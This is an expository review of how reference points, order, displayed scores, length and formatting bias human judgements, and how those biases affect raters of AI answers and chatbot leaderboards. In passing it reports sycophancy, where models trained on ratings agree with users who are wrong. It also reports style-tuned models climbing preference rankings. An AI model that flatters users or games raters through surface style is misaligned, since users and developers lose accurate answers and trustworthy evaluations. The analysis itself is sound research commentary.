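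An experiment by Rosch is the closest parallel to the campus studies. Rosch fixed one number at a point on a board and asked people to place a second number so that the gap showed how far apart the two felt. People left a smaller gap when the fixed number was round, such as 100, than when it was an ordinary number such as 103. Rosch found the same with pure and impure colours, and with upright and tilted lines. Round numbers therefore act like landmarks, and the error runs in the same direction. However, the participants answered by placing things in physical space and may have carried over habits from judging real distances, so the result is less independent of the spatial evidence than it first appears.

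### Reference points for digits and sizes

Reference points have two effects on judged distance, asymmetry and local stretching. The stretching appeared in Holyoak and Mah's coast experiment, where gaps near the imagined viewpoint seemed larger. In *Comparative Judgments with Numerical Reference Points*, Holyoak (1978) had already looked for a similar effect with digits. People saw a reference digit and judged which of two other digits was closer to it, or further from it. In three of the five experiments, statistical analysis showed that response times depended on the ratio of the two distances.

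With 1 as the reference digit, for instance, 2 and 3 are 1 and 2 units away, so one distance is double the other. The digits 8 and 9 are 7 and 8 units away, a ratio of only 1.14, which makes it harder to pick out the closer one, although the digits in each pair are one unit apart. A logarithmic curve like the one used earlier for the coasts behaves in much the same way, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the original numbers. But Holyoak measured how quickly people answered, and they could have been slower with 8 and 9 without believing that 2 and 3 are further apart. The students who imagined a coast did misjudge the gaps between cities.

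The wording of a question can also imply a reference point. In Holyoak's model, people judge from the large end of the scale when asked "Which is larger?" and from the small end when asked "Which is smaller?" Holyoak and Mah later tested whether a reference point implied only by the wording stretched judgements of size, and found a very small effect. An explicit instruction to imagine standing on a coast distorted judgements much more. The strength of a reference point may therefore depend on how firmly the task fixes it, and results from tasks that name a viewpoint are a poor guide to tasks that don't.

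### Gains, losses and the starting point

People also judge value against a reference point. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some starting level, often what they have now, and give much less weight to the total they will end up with.

In one experiment, students imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between a certain 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more; 84% took the certain 500. Other students imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and then chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000; 69% took the gamble. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 pounds for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, yet the starting sum reversed the majority's preference.

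The theory explains this with a curve that, like the one for the coasts, is steep near the reference point and flatter further away. In a version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to data in 1992, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25x^0.88. A certain gain of 500 is worth 237, and an even chance of gaining 1,000 is worth half of 437, or 218, so the certain gain is better. For losses the values are −534 and −491, so the gamble is better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which doesn't change either choice.)

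The multiplier of 2.25 has no counterpart in the model of the coasts. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but a city west of the viewpoint is no worse than one to the east. The multiplier can also make a preference depend on which option is the reference point. Suppose one flat is larger and another is quieter, and a tenant values each advantage at 1 when gaining it and 2.25 when losing it. Moving in either direction is worth 1 − 2.25, or −1.25, so a tenant in either flat would rather stay. The comparison depends on where it starts, as it did with the shed and the library, but here the cause is a dislike of losses, which plays no part in estimating a distance.

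### Is A better than B, or B better than A?

The direction of a comparison can change people's evaluations even when nobody has a stake in the answer. Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995), in *Asking comparative questions*, extended the work on similarity to judgements such as whether tennis is more or less exciting than soccer. When asked to compare traffic with industry as a source of air pollution, 45% of people said traffic was the larger source, but only 24% said so when asked to compare industry with traffic. Across four studies with 118 students and 617 adults, reversing the question sometimes reversed the ranking.

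Amos Tversky's focusing assumption offers an explanation. Someone asked about traffic thinks first of exhaust fumes and queues of lorries, and gives less weight to whatever comes to mind about factories. This extra attention to the subject's own features always lowers judged similarity, but it can raise or lower an evaluation, depending on whether those features are good or bad.

*Reasons for the Referent* starts from the finding that when people choose between two options, the second option's unique features, good or bad, disproportionately influence their preferences. If two job offers have the same salary, the second benefits when each has its own attractions and suffers when each has its own drawbacks. The effect shrank when participants first listed reasons about the options, apparently because they then considered the unique features of both. This supports the explanation that the bias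 comes from uneven attention.

Which option people treat as the subject isn't always obvious. In these choices the second option received the extra weight, but Tversky inferred from the Morse code errors that people compared the first signal with the second, which makes the first signal the subject. Unless the wording shows which item is the subject, a researcher can't predict from their order alone which one will benefit.

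All these experiments measure which option people prefer or how they rate it. Yamagishi and Miyamoto (1996), in *Asymmetries in Strength of Preference*, studied how large people judge the gap between two options to be, which is closer to a judgement of distance. People can give a different answer when asked how much better the superior option is than when asked how much worse the inferior option is. Yamagishi and Miyamoto attribute this to a shift in the weight people give to desirable and undesirable features. A person can therefore rank two options the same way under both questions but judge the gap between them differently.

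### Does dividing an amount make it seem larger?

The nearest equivalent of the route-angularity effect outside navigation is the numerosity heuristic, which Pelham and colleagues proposed in 1994. People using this heuristic judge an amount by the number of pieces it is divided into, without allowing enough for the size of the pieces.

Suppose two plates each hold 600 grams of cake, one cut into 4 slices and the other into 12. Someone who assumes that a slice weighs 100 grams would guess 400 and 1,200 grams from the count alone. If that person gives the count 20% of the weight and an accurate visual impression the rest, the estimates are 560 and 720 grams. Pelham and colleagues argued that people rely on the count more when a judgement is difficult or they are distracted. With half the weight on the count, the estimates become 500 and 900 grams.

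Hutcheson and Wedell's account of turns works the same way, since their participants relied more on the number of turns when they had more to remember. The scaling explanation, in which people underestimate large pieces relative to small ones, applies to cake as well as paths. With the same 0.9 power, the 12 slices would look about 12% larger in total than the 4. But scaling doesn't explain why distraction would make the error worse.

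The parallel is limited because dividing something into pieces doesn't reliably make it seem larger. In Sargent and colleagues' study, gates divided a walk into more parts, but people remembered the walk as shorter. In the experiments where each person explored only one virtual route, the number of turns made no detectable difference. A theory of why division sometimes makes things seem larger would have to explain these cases too.

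### One mechanism or several?

Barbara Tversky argues that the same principles organise spatial and social thinking. People see more differences among members of their own group than among outsiders, just as the students who imagined being on a coast judged the cities near it to be farther apart. People also see members of one category as alike even in irrelevant ways, just as they judge places within a group to be closer together. She counts the ratings of North Korea and China as the social version of the landmark effect.

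These parallels are a reason to look for a common mechanism, but they can't establish one, because different processes can produce the same pattern of answers. A comparison can depend on its direction because people scale a remembered distance, give extra weight to the subject's features, or dislike losses. Many kinds of judgement also follow a curve that flattens with distance from a reference point, so two such curves will probably look alike even if different processes produce them.

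More specific predictions separate the explanations better, but the evidence on them is mixed. The distraction results suggest that people fall back on counting in much the same way whether they are judging a route or an amount. That could be a single process, or a sensible strategy that people arrive at separately for each kind of judgement, because more pieces usually mean more of something. The asymmetries look less alike. Landmark effects fade with distance, while the similarity effect may not, and the similarity effect is much harder to reproduce. Direction-of-comparison effects on preference resemble the similarity results more than the campus ones, since the preference and similarity effects both seem to depend on which item's features people are thinking about.

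The spatial error with turns is also separate from any preference. The walker on the winding route and the person looking at 12 slices of cake both overestimate an amount, but neither has said that anything is better. The same overestimate can push a preference either way, depending on whether the person wants more of the thing or less. A hungry person may want the plate that seems to hold more cake, but someone in a hurry will avoid the route that seems longer, and a bill split into 12 payments would be less welcome if the division made it look larger.

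## Do reference points shift raters' judgements of AI outputs?

A rater who compares two answers has several possible reference points: the answer read first, the items rated earlier, a model answer or score that the developer supplies, and the rater's own opinion. To find out whether one of these changes a judgement, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the answers the same. Many findings about unreliable raters come from studies that did not do this, so they show that ratings vary but not why.

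### The answer read first

The basic test for an order effect is to show some raters answer A on the left and B on the right, show others the reverse, and see whether their choices differ.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, collected data that could show whether raters favour the first answer, but does not report how often they chose the left-hand one. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, which appeared side by side in random positions. Across these 1,000 choices, chance would rarely move the left-hand answer's share more than about 3 percentage points from 50% (somewhat more if each person tends to favour one side), so a share of 60% would stand out. Ghafouri and colleagues list order effects among the ways ratings can go wrong and recommend varying the order to detect them, but they don't test for them either.

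Position can strongly affect people's choices when they have no other basis for choosing. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. But AI answers usually differ in ways raters can see, so the effect on their ratings could be much smaller.

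Counting how often raters choose the left or right answer could also miss a real order effect. In the experiments on choosing between job offers and similar options, people gave extra weight to the second option's unique features, good or bad. Suppose raters do the same, and choose the second answer 60% of the time when both answers have distinct merits but 40% of the time when both have distinct flaws. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, raters will choose the second answer half the time overall. An experimenter would have to analyse good and bad pairs separately and control which answer people read first, because someone who sees two answers side by side can start with either.

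### The items rated before

In the PRISM dataset, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Perhaps the greeting looked poor after an impressive answer and good after a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues did not examine what the person had rated just before, so their analysis can't test this explanation.

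A modest influence from the previous item could not explain such a large difference, though. Suppose a rater's score is 80% their own judgement and 20% the score they gave the previous item. Previous scores can differ by at most 100 points, so they can change the new score by at most 20. The previous score would need a weight of at least 90% to produce a difference of 90 points.

Earlier items should distort pairwise comparisons less than they distort scores. If an excellent earlier answer makes the next two look 8 points worse, scores of 70 and 60 become 62 and 52, and the rater still prefers the first. Earlier items can change the choice only if they affect the two answers differently, for example if a run of factual errors makes the rater more alert to accuracy. Evidence that earlier items affect scores would therefore not be good evidence that they affect comparisons, which developers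 mostly use.

Earlier items might also change how the rater feels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who propose a way to audit AI systems for the effects of raters' working conditions, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the rating work or from other jobs for the same contractor, such as labelling harmful content. This could look like a reference-point effect in the data, since judgements would drift during a working session as distressing prompts accumulated. It would not be one, because the rater isn't comparing the new answer with an earlier one.

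Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing content. This has not been tested, and testing it requires companies' private records of what each rater saw. Their planned pilot study would instead give 200 prompts, some distressing and some neutral, to three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3, and measure features such as how early each answer acknowledges the user's feelings. The pilot could establish whether the measurements are reliable and whether the versions differ, but they acknowledge that it could not show that raters' stress caused any difference. The evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

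### A supplied answer or score

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed scores to people choosing between paths on a map rather than pieces of text. Participants first learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. They then chose which path in each pair of short paths showed better behaviour.

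The researchers scored each path in two ways. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle collects along the path. Regret is the number of points the path loses compared with the best possible play. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. One path goes three moves straight towards it, and another goes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up the only coin. Their partial returns are −3 and −2, so the second path scores better on that measure. But the first vehicle can still finish the game with 40 points, the best possible total, while the second can finish with at most 35. Their regrets are therefore 0 and 5, so the first path is better when judged by regret.

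Of the participants whose data the researchers kept, 39 saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42, the control group, saw neither. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the first two groups' judgements matched the score they saw more closely than the control group's did (p < 0.01 for both differences).

A displayed score can therefore change which path people prefer. The scores in the game were correct and saved participants a calculation, so it made sense to follow them. This means the result isn't evidence of anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number even when it is wrong or irrelevant.

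An experimenter could test anchoring with AI answers by showing two groups the same answer with different, arbitrary scores, perhaps presented as another rater's opinion, and then asking participants for their own ratings. If people who saw 80 gave an average rating of 68 and people who saw 40 gave 60, a 40-point difference in the score shown would have moved the average rating by 8 points. A similar experiment could vary the quality of a reference answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran neither test.

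### Training, wording and instructions

Showing people the correct scores is impractical when collecting ratings, because a developer who had those scores wouldn't need raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also tried training people and changing the question they were asked.

In the training experiment, three groups of ten people judged the same 50 pairs of paths. One group had learned to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret, and each group's judgements followed the measure it had learned more closely than the control group's did. The researchers then trained new participants on the delivery game but had them judge paths in a spaceship game. Only training in partial return still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people out, and participants trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating.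 Untrained people also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Groups of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05), but asking about decision-making made no significant difference.

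The effect of a new question can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where each path ended as well as the points collected along it. Choices did not move significantly in that direction but did move significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

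The results on training and wording are fragile because the groups were small. The statistical tests compared individual choices, but one person's choices are not independent of each other, so a few unusual participants could have produced a significant difference.

These interventions also change which property people judge, which might itself change their answers. None of them reversed the direction of a comparison, which is the wording change that affected people's answers about traffic and industry.

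Rating projects commonly tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is therefore partly survey research and partly content moderation, and that the resulting preferences reflect the developer's instructions and choice of raters. They base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They ran no experiment, so they can't show how much a particular instruction shifts ratings.

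Raters may also answer differently depending on what they think the ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their responses when they believed an AI system would learn from those responses, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they wanted.

### The rater's own belief

Language models trained on human ratings often agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced part of it to the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount that Sharma's team analysed existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

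An analysis of existing data can't fully separate agreement from other qualities that come with it. The finding also concerns the user's belief, which is the rater's own if the rater wrote the prompt but otherwise may not be. A rater who reads someone else's conversation may disagree with the user but still prefer an answer that humours them, perhaps because it seems more polite.

Some later work, such as Shapira and colleagues' 2026 study of reward models, examines the consequences of this preference for agreement but doesn't measure it in raters. The 2025 sycophancy studies that Wu reviews mostly measured AI systems. Kim and Khashabi, for instance, found that conversational framing makes models more likely to give way to a user's objection. Such results can't show how strongly raters prefer agreement, because a system's sycophancy may also come from its base model or the last stage of training.

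An experiment could first ask raters for their opinions and then have raters with opposite opinions judge the same two answers. It should also vary the user's opinion in the prompt, so that some raters agree with the user and others don't. If raters choose the answer that matches their own opinion whatever the user thinks, their own belief is responsible. If they choose the answer that matches the user's opinion, they are rewarding answers for pleasing the user.

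Raters are sometimes right to prefer answers that agree with their own beliefs. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia should mark down an answer that says Sydney. To find cases where this preference is a mistake, the experimenter needs questions that have known answers but that some raters get wrong.

A strong preference for agreement would not show that a rater's belief distorts judgement the way an imagined coast does. Suppose answers to a political question lie along a line, and a rater dislikes each answer in proportion to its distance from their own view. The rater will prefer the nearer of two answers, but a one-step difference between them will matter equally at any distance. Suppose instead that the rater's dislike follows the logarithmic curve used earlier for the coasts, and that the judged gap between two answers sets the log odds of choosing the nearer one.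 The rater will then choose the nearer answer 60% of the time when the answers are 1 and 2 steps away, but only 53% of the time when they are 8 and 9 steps away. An experimenter would need pairs of answers at several distances from the rater's view to tell these cases apart.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Inconsistency is easier to measure than the effect of a reference point. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts. They used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

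For PRISM, a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but about 44,000 pairs gives a rate of 55% instead of 20%. The larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have good reason to score differently, so the 20% figure seems safer.

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt and answer were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference, as with the greeting, and that in 14 the person had made up a preference on the spot. One person, for example, gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

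The PluriHarms results show both bias and noise. Two prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording moved ratings in a consistent direction. Some individuals also gave very different scores to two prompts about finding software weaknesses, but the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3), which suggests that those differences largely cancelled out. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may reasonably have seen one reactor prompt as more dangerous than the other.

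Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency when they found that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness flipped without the inconsistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

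A low ratio doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives five privacy prompts 90 each has a variance of 0, while one who gives them 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 has a variance of 800 but may have read them more carefully. The second rater also has a lower average, so this measure could make a careful rater look both inconsistent and lenient.

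That possibility matters because Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more lenient. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters, but if the halves are equal in size, leaving out the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

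The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters gave a different verdict on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. The simulation shows that the choice of raters can change a verdict, but it can't show which verdict is right or whether a reference point had any influence. The researchers also don't yet know whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

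### Choices that raters don't defend

Wu designed the experiment with 50 online workers to study choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. After each choice, the participant's answer briefly disappeared. On half of the trials, the next page showed one answer, described it as the participant's choice, and asked why it was better. On four of these trials per person, it was the answer they had rejected. In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the participant's explanation did not mention a mix-up.

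People who failed to report the swap did not necessarily accept the other answer. In 69 of the 200 trials, the explanation still fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. In 42 it fitted the replacement, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. One person chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus, but when shown a replacement that called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. Others may have noticed a swap and said nothing, as nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

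The experiment suggests that many of these preferences were weak, but it doesn't show a reference-point effect. The swap took place after participants had chosen, so it can't have influenced which answer they preferred. The swap was also harder to spot because the explanation page showed only one answer.

Wu might have found a reference-point effect by showing people the same pairs again. In an earlier experiment with faces, Johansson and colleagues found that people's false beliefs about their past choices influenced their later choices. If raters likewise favoured an answer because they believed they had chosen it before, the supposed earlier choice would be acting as a reference point.

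The 91% figure is not an error rate for training data, because ordinary rating projects record the original choice and have no reason to swap it. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but that experiment doesn't measure how often raters produce wrong labels.

### When one answer is clearly better

Many comparisons may be too easy for reference points to matter much. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the Bradley–Terry model suggests that a distortion would then change few choices. An order effect of 0.41 in log odds raises the chance of choosing one of two equal answers from 50% to 60%. If one answer scores 3 points higher, raters choose it 95% of the time without an order effect, 97% when the order favours it and 93% when the order is against it.

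PluriHarms provides a rough check on how stable the easier judgements are. For four pairs of prompts, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. Raters scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other in only 31 of 392 judgements (8%), and some of these reversals may have been honest disagreement with the researchers.

How reassuring this is depends on how many comparisons are easy. Wu took the pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a large public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original raters about 63% of the time. If every pair had the same gap in quality and everyone chose independently, 63% agreement would mean that each person picked the better answer about 75% of the time. An order effect of 0.41 would then raise that figure to 82%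 or lower it to 67%, depending on whether the better answer came first.

Easy comparisons may also become rarer as AI systems improve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) assumes that a system becomes harder to supervise as its abilities move further beyond its overseer's. An expert may see at once that one of two long proofs is wrong, but a rater who can't follow either proof will have to choose on some other basis.

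## Do length, formatting and visible steps make an answer seem better than it is?

A rater who can't follow either of two long proofs can still see that one has eight numbered steps and the other has three paragraphs. Steps, headings and list items are the closest thing in an AI answer to turns on a route, because they divide the answer into more noticeable parts without adding to what it says. Length is different because a longer answer does contain more words, so a rater who notices this is wrong only if they take the extra words for extra quality.

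### What the comparison with routes predicts

Suppose an experimenter presents a 200-word answer that makes six points, once as two paragraphs and once as six numbered items. The words and their order stay the same. If dividing an answer affects judgment in the same way as adding turns to a route or cutting a cake into more slices, raters should judge the numbered version more thorough. They should also judge a calculation more thorough when the same working is split into eight short steps instead of four longer ones.

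These judgements have a correct answer. Both versions make six points, so a rater who says that the numbered one covers more is wrong.

It is less clear that raters would also think the numbered version is better. Some will want thoroughness, but a user who asked for a quick reply may be put off by an answer that seems long. Other raters may prefer the list because it is easier to read, which is a sensible reason unrelated to misjudging how much it covers. A test of the comparison with routes therefore has to ask raters how thorough each answer seems as well as which one they prefer.

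### How often do people choose the longer answer?

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tested how well simple written rules reproduce people's past choices. One rule was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57.7% of choices in PRISM and 57.1% in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. On AlpacaEval, a smaller dataset of 648 comparisons, it matched 52.2%.

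These figures rely on a language model's judgment instead of a word count. GPT-4o-mini read each pair and decided which answer fitted the rule. The rule describes excessive length, so a long answer that needed its length might not have qualified. The figures measure how often people chose the answer that GPT-4o-mini considered wordier, which is probably the longer one in most pairs but not all. In log odds, 57.1% is about 0.29.

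A rule based on actual length did worse on another set of human choices. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), picking the longer reply was one of several simple rules that matched between 51.8% and 52.9% of people's preferences. An earlier version of the study looked at only 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average. When the preference for longer replies is this weak, a sample of a few hundred pairs can easily show the opposite.

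### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, with one strength score for each AI model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group behind the site, describes how the group added the style of the two answers to the formula. With length alone it becomes:

log odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

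LMSYS measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. It divided the difference between two answers' lengths by their total length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. It put this length term on a standard scale before fitting. The fitted γ shows how strongly votes follow length among models of equal strength. LMSYS added similar terms for the numbers of list items, headings and pieces of bold text.

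| Style features in the formula | Length | List items | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the formula, an answer one unit longer on the standard scale wins about 56% of votes against an equally strong model. One more unit of list items raises the win rate from 50% to less than 51%. The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large before LMSYS added length to the formula, so most of the apparent preference for lists went along with a preference for longer answers.

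With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment in another public arena. That adjustment also accounts for how long each answer took to load.

### Do more list items win more votes?

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a larger analysis of about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It measured only the text users could see when voting and controlled for which model wrote each answer. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

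| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and wording as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The number of list items, the closest measure in these data to the number of turns on a route, made no statistically significant difference after the full adjustment. Headings, which also divide an answer, were still associated with winning. Bold text, which makes particular words stand out but doesn't divide the answer, had the strongest link of the three. The votes are therefore more consistent with people being attracted to salient features than with people counting parts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because long answers tend to have headings, lists and bold text together, and the estimate for each feature depends on which others are in the formula.

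The two arenas seem to disagree about length. On Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for length was eight times that of any kind of formatting, while on Compar:IA one standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, less than bold did. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the figures aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS used proportional differences and their own analysis used raw ones. Extra length mattered much more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%). Half of the answers on Compar:IA had more than 691 tokens, so many may have been past the point where more text helps.

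Hutcheson and Wedell's participants relied more on the number of turns in a path when they remembered less about its length. Similarly, bold text on Compar:IA raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked at least two. People may need surface cues less when they have seen more of each model's work. However, users decide whether to ask another question, so the two groups of conversations could differ in many other ways.

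### Confident tone and technical wording

In 2024, Hosking and colleagues reported that people who rate AI answers sometimes favour assertiveness over truthfulness. Later evidence on confident tone is mixed. Findeis and colleagues tested the rule of choosing the answer that takes a definitive stance without nuance. It matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena choices but only 49.1% of PRISM choices, which is no better than chance. PRISM concentrates on values and controversial topics, where people may dislike an answer that takes a side. The Chatbot Arena figure is less certain than the identical figure for length, because the rule applied to only about 580 pairs.

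The same data show a much stronger preference for specific answers over vague ones. When GPT-4o-mini judged an answer to be overly general and vague, people rejected it about 73% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 74% of the time in PRISM. Confident answers are often more specific, and raters have good reason to prefer specific answers, so confidence is hard to study on its own.

Deliberately flawed answers make it easier to see what raters overlook. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji introduced different kinds of fault into answers and had crowd workers and experts judge them. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A short answer may leave out what the user needed, but ranking bad grammar below false information is hard to defend. Anyone can see grammatical mistakes, but a rater has to know or check the facts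 to notice a factual error.

The evidence that people prefer technical wording is weaker. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a lot of jargon, it was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured as a list, it was the recorded choice 65.5% of the time.

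On Compar:IA, varied vocabulary had the strongest positive link with winning after the full adjustment. It was measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, which had almost no relation to length. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. Good writing can increase this measure, but so can technical terms, which is why Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it richness.

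Friendly answers also tend to win. Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, had a language model classify the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this second result to some users asking the chatbot to insult them and rewarding the one that does it well. The tone is part of what those users asked for, so rewarding it is not a mistake.

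An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in Arena's rankings when the site adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, which suggests that part of the model's appeal was stylistic. Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference", according to an earlier statement by the site's operators (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Why a link with winning is not yet a bias

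Raters who ignore length can still choose the longer answer most of the time. Suppose they care only about whether an answer is correct, and toss a coin when both are right or both are wrong. If 70% of the longer answers and 50% of the shorter ones are correct (invented figures), only the longer answer is correct in 35% of pairs, and only the shorter one in 15%. The longer answer also wins half of the remaining 50% by coin toss, so it wins 60% of the time overall, which is more than in any of the data on length above.

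The confound can also hide a real bias. If the longer answers were less accurate, with the same figures reversed, unbiased raters would choose them 40% of the time. A bias towards length could raise that to 50%, and a researcher would see no preference. So the datasets in which longer answers barely win are not evidence that raters are unbiased about length.

Adding more features to the formula does not solve this. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may make it both longer and more likely to be right, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a feature as spurious if an answer's true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. They note that preference data alone can't fully separate spurious features from relevant ones.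 Length is particularly hard to classify because it is partly informative.

If the preference for formatting were purely a bias, removing it should make an arena's ranking agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings, with and without an adjustment for formatting, against seven such benchmarks. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, but every difference was small enough to be chance. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. These results don't support the claim that style control makes the ranking more accurate. They also don't show that voters are right to favor formatting, because benchmarks that score only the final answer don't measure how clearly a model explains it.

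### Changing the feature and keeping the answer

The most direct evidence about length comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026). Language models wrote outputs at several intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, and the better outputs were longer on average in every task. The researchers then made new versions of pairs in which the better output was shorter, and people who had judged the original pair judged the new one.

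The calculation assumes that a win rate has two parts, one due to length and one due to everything else, and that swapping the lengths reverses only the part due to length. In one set of comparisons, the better output originally won 74.4% of the time, 24.4 percentage points above an even split. Length accounted for 15.8 of those points and everything else for 8.6. The implied win rate after the swap is 50 + 8.6 − 15.8, or 42.8%, so people tended to choose the worse output once it was the longer one. Length also accounted for about two thirds of the advantage in the paper's other figures.

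This is much stronger evidence than a correlation in arena votes, because the researchers changed the lengths themselves. It still does not isolate length, because cutting the better output to a word limit may have removed useful analysis, and expanding the worse one may have added some. The paper says that the calculation does not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

Counterfactual pairs are an attempt to isolate the effect of a feature such as length or formatting. If both versions of an answer contain the same facts, a preference for one can't be due to greater accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any general effect of rewriting, such as smoother sentences, should be present in both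 versions.

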